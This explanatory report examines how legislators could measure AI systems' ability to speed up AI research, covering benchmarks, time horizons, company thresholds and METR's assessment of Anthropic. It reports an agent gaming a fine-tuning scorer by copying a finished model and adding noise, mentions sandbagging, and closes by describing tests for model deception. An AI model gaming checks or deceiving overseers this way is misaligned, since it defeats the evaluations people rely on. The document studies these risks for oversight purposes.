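In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, one of the first realistic tests of research engineering. It consists of seven problems. In one of them, the participant receives a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new examples) and must make the script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour.

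Both people and AI agents attempt the task. An agent is a model combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, edit files and see the results. Every participant starts with the same instructions, the working script and a computer with suitable chips. The human experts had eight hours and could look for the slow parts of the script, rewrite them and time the new version. METR gave agents various time limits. Agents used the time for either one long attempt or several short ones, in which case METR counted only the best.

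An automatic scorer then measures how long the finished script takes. To make the seven tasks comparable, METR converts each result to a scale on which the original script scores 0 and a strong solution prepared in advance scores 1. For this task, the conversion uses logarithms, so each halving of the running time earns the same number of points:

score = log(T₀ / T) ÷ log(T₀ / Tᵣ),

where T₀ is the running time of the original script, Tᵣ that of the prepared solution and T that of the participant's script. Suppose the original takes 300 seconds and the prepared solution 100. A participant who gets the time down to 150 seconds scores log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.63. One who reaches 60 seconds scores 1.46, since nothing stops a participant from beating the prepared solution.

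The human baseline comes from 71 attempts by 61 experts across the seven tasks. In 2024, whether the best AI agents outscored the experts depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per task, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. A law that referred to "the level of human experts" on such a test would therefore have to specify the number of hours.

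An agent can also fool an automatic scorer. One agent in the fine-tuning task wrote a script that skipped the training, copied the finished model and added a little noise so that the copy looked freshly trained. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to look for such tricks in its test runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An official test would need the same review, and a developer whose model is close to a legal threshold might well dispute the reviewers' decisions.

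Two other tests from that period cover what RE-Bench does not. MLE-Bench, from OpenAI, uses 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given set of data. These are more varied than RE-Bench's seven tasks, and their leaderboards provide a human baseline. In the original study, from October 2024, the best agent would have won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, asks an agent to reproduce the results of 20 research papers by writing all the code itself. No single number measures success at this, so the papers' authors helped to break the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model checks which ones the agent has met. The best agent at the time averaged 21%.

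Those scores are now out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent experiments in which agents outperformed human experts on automatically scored research tasks. In one, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model. In another, they looked for better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

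Testers have begun to use such tasks to compare AI models as assistants instead. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with help from one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot on a single task. Because both groups had AI help, the figure measures the benefit of the newer model over the older one, not the benefit of AI over working alone.

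### The time horizon

Scores from separate benchmarks are hard to compare, since 60% on one may reflect more ability than 80% on another. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR proposed using the time a skilled person needs for a task as a common unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

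METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a single very slow attempt affects less. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

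p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 whatever the value of k.

Suppose a hypothetical model makes 30 attempts each at one-hour, four-hour and sixteen-hour tasks, and succeeds 24, 15 and 6 times, or 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. A curve with h = 4 hours and k = 1 passes through all three points. At one hour, for example, it gives 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The model's 50% horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour. Real results don't fit this neatly, so METR uses the curve that comes closest.

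The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. A horizon of eight hours also doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an employee's work. The people METR times are new to each task, as a freelance contractor would be, and the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas much real work depends on knowing a project and the people involved. Results vary even among test tasks of similar length. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

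The horizons have grown very quickly. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), the longest horizon measured at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* by Faisal (2026), by November 2026 recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

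The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is too wide for most legal purposes. If a law had set its threshold at 8, 20 or 40 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above it. At the recent rate of growth, the gap between the two ends of the interval equals about 13 months of progress.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR reported in November 2026 that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One reason is saturation, meaning that models now solve so many of the available tasks that the test hardly distinguishes one model from another. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using.

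Suppose that k is still 1, as in the earlier example, that the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours, and that a stronger model succeeds in 27 of its 30 attempts at them. The odds of success are then 27 to 3, or 9 to 1, and the curve puts the 50% horizon at 9 × 16 = 144 hours, far beyond any task the model has attempted. One more success would raise the estimate to 224 hours, and one fewer would lower it to 104. If the model succeeded every time, the curve would set no upper limit on the horizon.

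The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, and METR has done so repeatedly. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But timing people on long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If three experts spent 40 hours on each of 20 new tasks, that would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of work for one person, and some attempts would fail. Testers therefore estimate many of the times. Barry, who has analysed the method for METR, wrote in an online comment that only about five of the 30 longest tasks in the earlier set had measured human times. Faisal reports that most human times in the November set are also estimates.

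Errors in the human times affect the horizon more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in November, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a reported horizon of 40 hours might then have a true horizon of 17 or 92 hours. This is a problem for legislators because a legal threshold depends on the horizon, the less reliable of the two figures. At the current pace, an error of that size would set off a trigger about four months too early or too late.

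The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model could therefore raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for claims about the long-term trend than for a threshold of many hours.

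A larger doubt is that the tasks may leave out some of what real work requires. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix faults in real software and automatic checks decide whether the fixes work. Naam (2026) makes a similar point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

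The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam compares the internal data with estimates derived from a broader capability index, which adds error, and because employees may give a model tasks that nobody could complete as stated. The gap is still probably real, because OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. A long horizon on tidy tasks is good evidence that a model can do research engineering, but weaker evidence that it can replace a researcher.

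### Tests of research judgement

METR's November update included some tasks that have no automatic scorer. In one, models designed a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers graded the designs. They judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, so the results are weak evidence of how fast models are improving at them.

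Another approach is to test a single element of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time, even after they had discussed their disagreements and the study had kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. A perfect score would mean that a model agrees with one group of experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

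*TastyBench*, an early-stage research update, uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations in place of the experts' opinion. Models read summaries of papers and predicted which of two would gather citations faster. Models near the frontier did this badly. However, the test's designers suspect that citations are a flawed measure, because a paper can be popular without speeding up AI research, and a company may keep its most useful findings to itself.

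In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could invent a method that matched one developed by human researchers. The models recovered little of the human method's gain. For example, if a human method raised a score from 50 to 70, a model that reached 52 would have recovered a tenth of the gain. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from this early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

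Kirgis and colleagues set the broader task of completing a whole research project. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing credit and full internet access. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

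The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to poor judgement. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model credit unspent.

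The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases could explain a slightly low mark, but are unlikely to explain clear rejections from confident reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures.

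### How the strong and weak results fit together

These papers are worse than one might expect from agents that beat human experts on automatically scored research tasks. Newer models do not explain the gap, because those successes were already public when Kirgis and colleagues published their study.

The tests measure different parts of research. On a scored task, somebody has already chosen the question and the measure of success, so an agent can make many small changes and keep the ones that raise the score. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed to recognise that their whole approach was failing and start again. Running experiments more efficiently would have helped them little, because they had plenty of resources left and were using them on the wrong things.

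An agent's weakest skill limits how many research projects it can complete. Suppose a project needs a good idea, sound experiments and working code, and an agent's chances of managing these are 10%, 90% and 95%. If the chances are independent, the agent will complete 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 9%, of its projects. Perfect experiments and code would raise this only to 10%. Testing the agent only on experiments and code would make it look like an excellent researcher, even though it would fail most tests that required a complete project.

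The human comparison also differs. RE-Bench compared agents with people who had a few hours to do the same task. Epoch AI compared models with a method that had already succeeded, perhaps after many other researchers' ideas had failed. The reviewers of the two rejected papers had spent months on the same questions. A model can beat a recruited expert on a set problem and still be far behind the best result in a research field.

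For a law on self-improvement, the failures are only partly reassuring, because a company can let its staff supply the ideas and use models for the engineering, where they are already strong. No test of a single model can measure how much this speeds up the company as a whole, so that has to be measured separately.

### What a law could take from these tests

Tests of research engineering are most useful for identifying models that cannot automate AI research. If a model fails at tasks that take a person an hour, despite good elicitation and without sandbagging, a regulator can be fairly confident that it will not do so. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model can automate research, since the model may still lack judgement.

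Legislators who want to attach duties to a pass would have to specify the score, the time and computing power allowed, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the human comparison, and whether a person or a program does the scoring. A time horizon could serve as the threshold only if the test had enough long tasks to measure it. Even then, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, so a threshold set at half the level thought dangerous would give less than four months' warning.

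When a model is tested on complete research projects, acceptance of its papers at a scientific conference would be a poor legal trigger, even though it looks independent and costs the state nothing. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Repeated submission makes acceptance even less reliable. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one success. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could submit nothing. Grading by the original authors is more informative, but it takes experts days and depends on a supply of unpublished work, so regulators could use it for only a few models.

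A saturated test cannot serve as a legal trigger at any threshold. Suppose all current frontier models score between 95% and 100%. A threshold of 90% would cover them all, which a compute threshold could do with less effort. A threshold of 98% would separate them largely by luck and by faults in the questions that models still get wrong. A model that could run a research laboratory by itself would get the same 100% as one that is only very good at engineering, so the trigger would miss the change that legislators wanted to catch.

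A test that every model fails is more useful, because the first pass would reveal a new capability. Tasks like Epoch AI's are therefore better candidates for a trigger than most engineering benchmarks, but they lose much of their value once newer models have learned the method humans used from their training data. A regulator would need a stock of unpublished problems and would have to replace each one once its solution became public, even if no model had solved it.

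## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

An assessor can measure how much AI speeds up a company's research as a whole by comparing the company's current rate of progress with its rate in an earlier period, which gives the acceleration factor. This figure includes the delays caused by bad judgement and wasted experiments, which a test of engineering skill leaves out. However, the assessor must also estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

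### The companies' own thresholds

Three leading developers have written thresholds for self-improvement into their safety policies. The most detailed is in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic would reach its threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

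Dramatic acceleration has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities that is twice as fast as both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to other factors such as extra staff or computing power, so that progress would probably accelerate even more if the trend continued.

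Anthropic explains "double" with an example in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

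In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold in two, according to the update log on its website. The lower level, which gave an earlier warning, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The 2026 threshold has no such lower level, although the company writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones.

OpenAI set two levels for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI named two signs of it. One is an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. The other is improvement by a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's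 example was a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also had two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, though DeepMind gave no figure for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

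The same speed-up could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's. If AI tripled the rate of progress, the increase would exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's fivefold condition, and DeepMind would have to interpret the word "substantially" in its own threshold.

### Is a fivefold speed-up too late?

Critics argue that OpenAI's Critical level would take effect long after the danger had begun, and the arithmetic supports them. If "several months" means six, a company moving at five times its 2024 pace will have made 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it meets the condition. Even if three months were enough, it would have made 15. In OpenAI's example, where a new generation arrives every four weeks, six generations would pass in six months.

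These figures exclude progress made while the pace was rising to a factor of five. If the pace rose steadily from one to five over the preceding year, it would average three, and that year would add 36 months of progress. By the time the company met the condition, its models would have advanced by five and a half years in 18 months.

OpenAI could reply that the fivefold condition is a backstop, since the High level and the better-than-human research agent might both come earlier. The High level probably would, but the research agent is less reassuring. OpenAI did not specify a test for it, and a model that outperforms the best human scientists might well arrive only after AI had already greatly sped up research.

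A waiting period makes sense because one unusually successful model can make a few months look like a new trend, and a company should not have to halt its work over a fluke. OpenAI could keep the six months but lower the speed-up it requires. A twofold speed-up sustained for six months amounts to 12 months of progress at the earlier rate, which leaves much more time to respond.

### The February and August reports

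Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it judges its own models against its thresholds. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research. The case relied heavily on unpublished evidence, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists as internal research test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

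METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but not with its argument. It objected that the survey was poorly framed, had too few respondents and offered answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

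Anthropic's next report, published in August, described the situation on 15 July, a week after the current policy took effect. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) makes clear that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI.

METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was a factor of just under 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private data that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator.

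The public statement was accurate if 1.97 is taken at face value, but the gap of 0.03 below 2 is far smaller than the likely error in any such estimate. "Not yet" suggested a distance from the threshold that the company could not have measured. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

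### How METR estimated the rate of progress

On the same day, METR published a broader study of the pace of Anthropic's AI development. METR's staff had spent the eleven weeks to the end of October reviewing the company's data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and had held about 15 interviews. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can examine little beyond the benchmark results.

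Those results come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to put models on one scale even when they have not taken the same tests. A statistical model estimates the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

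where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

METR calculated an acceleration factor by dividing the rate at which capability rose after October 2025 by the rate before it. If the index had gained 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the factor would be 1.9. The table gives METR's estimates and an earlier figure from one of Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes with new models). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the earlier figure for comparison.

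| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier figure, without the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is wide because the scale depends partly on assumptions. Stretching only the top of the scale would change the factor, although multiplying every value on the index by the same number would not. Suppose that three models released six months apart have capabilities of 100, 105 and 115, so that the rate of progress has doubled. The size of the last step depends on how much harder the most difficult benchmarks are than the ones below them. If an analyst assumes a smaller gap in difficulty, the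 third model might come out at 110, and the acceleration disappears. METR tried several assumptions about how difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, most fitted the data about equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the data which is right.

The main interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models, which also changes the result. METR included models that Anthropic never released, dating each from the day most employees could use it. The later internal models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

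Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case the estimate from its models alone could be the better guide. Neither explanation is clearly right, and the difference between the two estimates is large for a legal threshold of 2.

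An index of general capability can also miss gains in a model's ability to do AI research. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, which Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* to be about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. If a developer builds models mainly to help its own staff, the index may understate how useful they are for research.

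### The choice of baseline

METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point because it requires comparing progress with the company's fastest extended progress, not with an average. If the fastest three generations before AI began to help had advanced 20% faster than METR's baseline, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.2).

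The baseline may also include some help from AI, which would bias the factor downwards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged a steady amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024, and that the amount began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. If AI had raised the average pace of the baseline period by 10%, the factor relative to unaided research would be 1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09, enough by itself to put Anthropic over its threshold.

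Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, make it harder to choose a baseline period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. The first of these models came out in late 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline. An assessor whose baseline ended before then would probably get a higher factor than METR did, and one whose baseline started afterwards would probably get a lower one. Both choices are defensible, because reasoning models were a human invention, so the progress they brought belongs in the unaided rate, but they may also have been a one-off gain that nobody should expect every year.

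### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company can move faster by hiring more people or buying more chips. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

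This figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Interviewees gave different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher recalled that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and said that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the speed-up, and some of what METR relied on to choose between these explanations is not public.

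The 80% share also changes what the factor means. If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of that, or 0.72, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 without it. The company is then progressing 1.9 times as fast as it used to, but only about 1.6 times (1.9 / 1.18) as fast as it would without AI. If AI's share stayed at 80%, Anthropic would have to move at about 2.7 times its old pace to be progressing twice as fast as it would without AI.

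Anthropic's policy is not entirely clear about which ratio counts. It requires a doubling relative to "both the rate we'd expect" and the fastest past rate, in the absence of significant AI contributions. If that last condition applies to both rates, the company must be moving twice as fast as it would without AI, and METR's central figures fall short of that. On a looser reading, the overall pace must have doubled and AI must plausibly be a substantial cause, in which case the company is very close to the threshold or has already passed it.

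Cotra (2026) takes the looser view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from the public version of the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic was more cautious that week, telling investors in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

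### From doubled progress to research labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' effective labour. Cotra's estimate of this increase takes a few steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

Cotra first assumes that a model's overall capability, which researchers call effective compute, is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. All the additional progress must then come from algorithms. In Anthropic's example, each of the two normally triples in a year. For the total to grow 81-fold while compute still triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. More generally, if algorithms normally contribute a share s of progress, they must speed up by a factor of

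1 + 1/s.

This gives 3 when s is one half and 2.5 when s is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens that range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The next assumption concerns how researchers find better algorithms. They need labour, but they also need computing power to try out their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gives both inputs equal weight:

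rate of algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. A twofold speed-up requires four times the labour, and a threefold speed-up requires nine times. The estimate that AI has multiplied research labour by roughly four to nine comes from this calculation.

Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, assuming that ideas get harder to find. A company that moves faster uses up the easy improvements sooner, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

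The equal weighting matters most, and there is little evidence for it. Raising labour's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower the range from 4–9 to 2.7–4.8, while cutting it to 0.3 would raise the range to 10–39. The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If some experiments have to run at full scale, there may be a pace that no amount of labour can exceed.

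The result also depends on the starting figure. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, algorithms would have to speed up by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.8, and labour would have to rise by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2. The calculation shows what a doubling would imply, but it cannot confirm that one has happened, because it assumes one.

### Why staff report a larger gain

Informal polls on Anthropic's Slack in October 2026 seem to give direct evidence of a gain in labour. On average, employees reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the calculated tenfold gain.

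The two figures measure different things. Cotra's tenfold gain means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. An employee who votes for 12 may be thinking only of the tasks they use the model for. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times faster at work that used to fill half the week and no faster at the rest. What used to be a week's work now takes 1/2 + 1/24 = 13/24 of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall.

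People also take on extra tasks that were not worth doing before AI made them quick, which can make a measure of speed too high. If a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in the time that one used to take, but needed only two, the gain in speed is tenfold but the gain in value is at most twofold. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a May survey of people who use AI tools at work.

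Self-reports are unreliable. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved a lot since then, and a real slowdown is now unlikely at Anthropic, but people may be no better at judging the size of the effect. METR treated the Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

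Code output is a convenient measure because a company can count it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher can do.

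A company's code output may grow eightfold and its staff may feel 12 times faster while its models improve at twice the old rate. These rates can differ because coding is only part of research labour, and labour is only one input to better models. A legislator who wanted a trigger at "a doubling" would have to specify which quantity must double, or companies using different measures would reach the trigger years apart.

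### What a statute would have to settle

In Anthropic's case, careful assessors disagreed despite having nearly the same facts. In August the company reported that it had not reached a twofold speedup. METR, which had access to the private figures, found it plausible that the company had. Part of the disagreement is about wording, but much of it comes from the choice of models, baseline and scale, on which the policy gives only partial guidance.

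The standard of proof alone can decide whether a law applies. METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A law that applied once the best estimate reached 2 would not yet cover Anthropic. It would if it applied once a factor of 2 was plausible. If a regulator had to be 95% confident, the law would not apply until the whole interval was above 2, by which time the true factor might be well over 2. Anthropic's own policy sets "plausible" as the standard for cause but sets no level of confidence for the doubling.

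A relative threshold also treats companies unequally. Suppose two developers' models both gain 20 points a year on the same index, but one developer's models used to gain 10 points a year and the other's 14. Their factors are 2.0 and 1.4, so only the first would meet a threshold of 2, although both are advancing equally fast and may be equally dangerous. A new company would have no baseline. Legislators could avoid these problems by using a common baseline for the whole industry, but they would have to fix it to particular years. If the law compared each year with the one before, a company that doubled its pace and then held it would return to a factor of 1 after a year.

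Measurement also takes time. Suppose a company's model scores normally rise by 10 points a year, with an uncertainty of 3 points either way, and that pace suddenly doubles. After three months, its newest model would score only 2.5 points above the old trend, which an assessor could not distinguish from noise. If the law also required three generations of models, as Anthropic does for its baseline, the delay would be longer, and the company would be progressing at twice its old pace throughout.

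Legislators can reduce some of these disagreements by choosing in advance the index, the baseline years and the rule for including unreleased models. They can't do the same for attribution, which in METR's assessment was a subjective estimate based partly on evidence the public cannot see, so it may be better to leave attribution out of the trigger. A law could require an outside examination whenever a company's progress doubles after subtracting the growth in training compute, which inspectors can check against records of chips and electricity. Some companies would then be examined merely because they had hired well or had a good year. The examiners would have to find that out, but a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by arguing that its speed-up had some other cause.

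## Testing for deception

An assessor can look up how much code a company merged last quarter, but nobody has a record of the times a model successfully deceived its overseers. Some testers therefore create situations in which a model could gain by misleading someone, and watch what it does. Others test whether a model is able to mislead people who are watching closely, regardless of whether it is inclined to. A law that referred only to "deception" would let each company choose the kind of test that suited it.

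### What testers count as deception

The narrowest tests look for false statements. A wrong answer alone does not show deception, because the model may have made a mistake. To tell the difference, a tester can first ask a neutral question to find out what the model takes to be true, then ask it again where a different answer would be useful, such as when the model has to sell a product with a known fault. If the answer changes, the model has probably said something it took to be false.

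Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they miss deception through silence or misleading truths. *AI Deception* uses a wider definition. It compares the listener's belief with the model's own, so the listener's belief need not be false. If a model wrongly thinks its program is broken but tells the user that it works to get the job signed off, it has deceived the user, even though the program does work.

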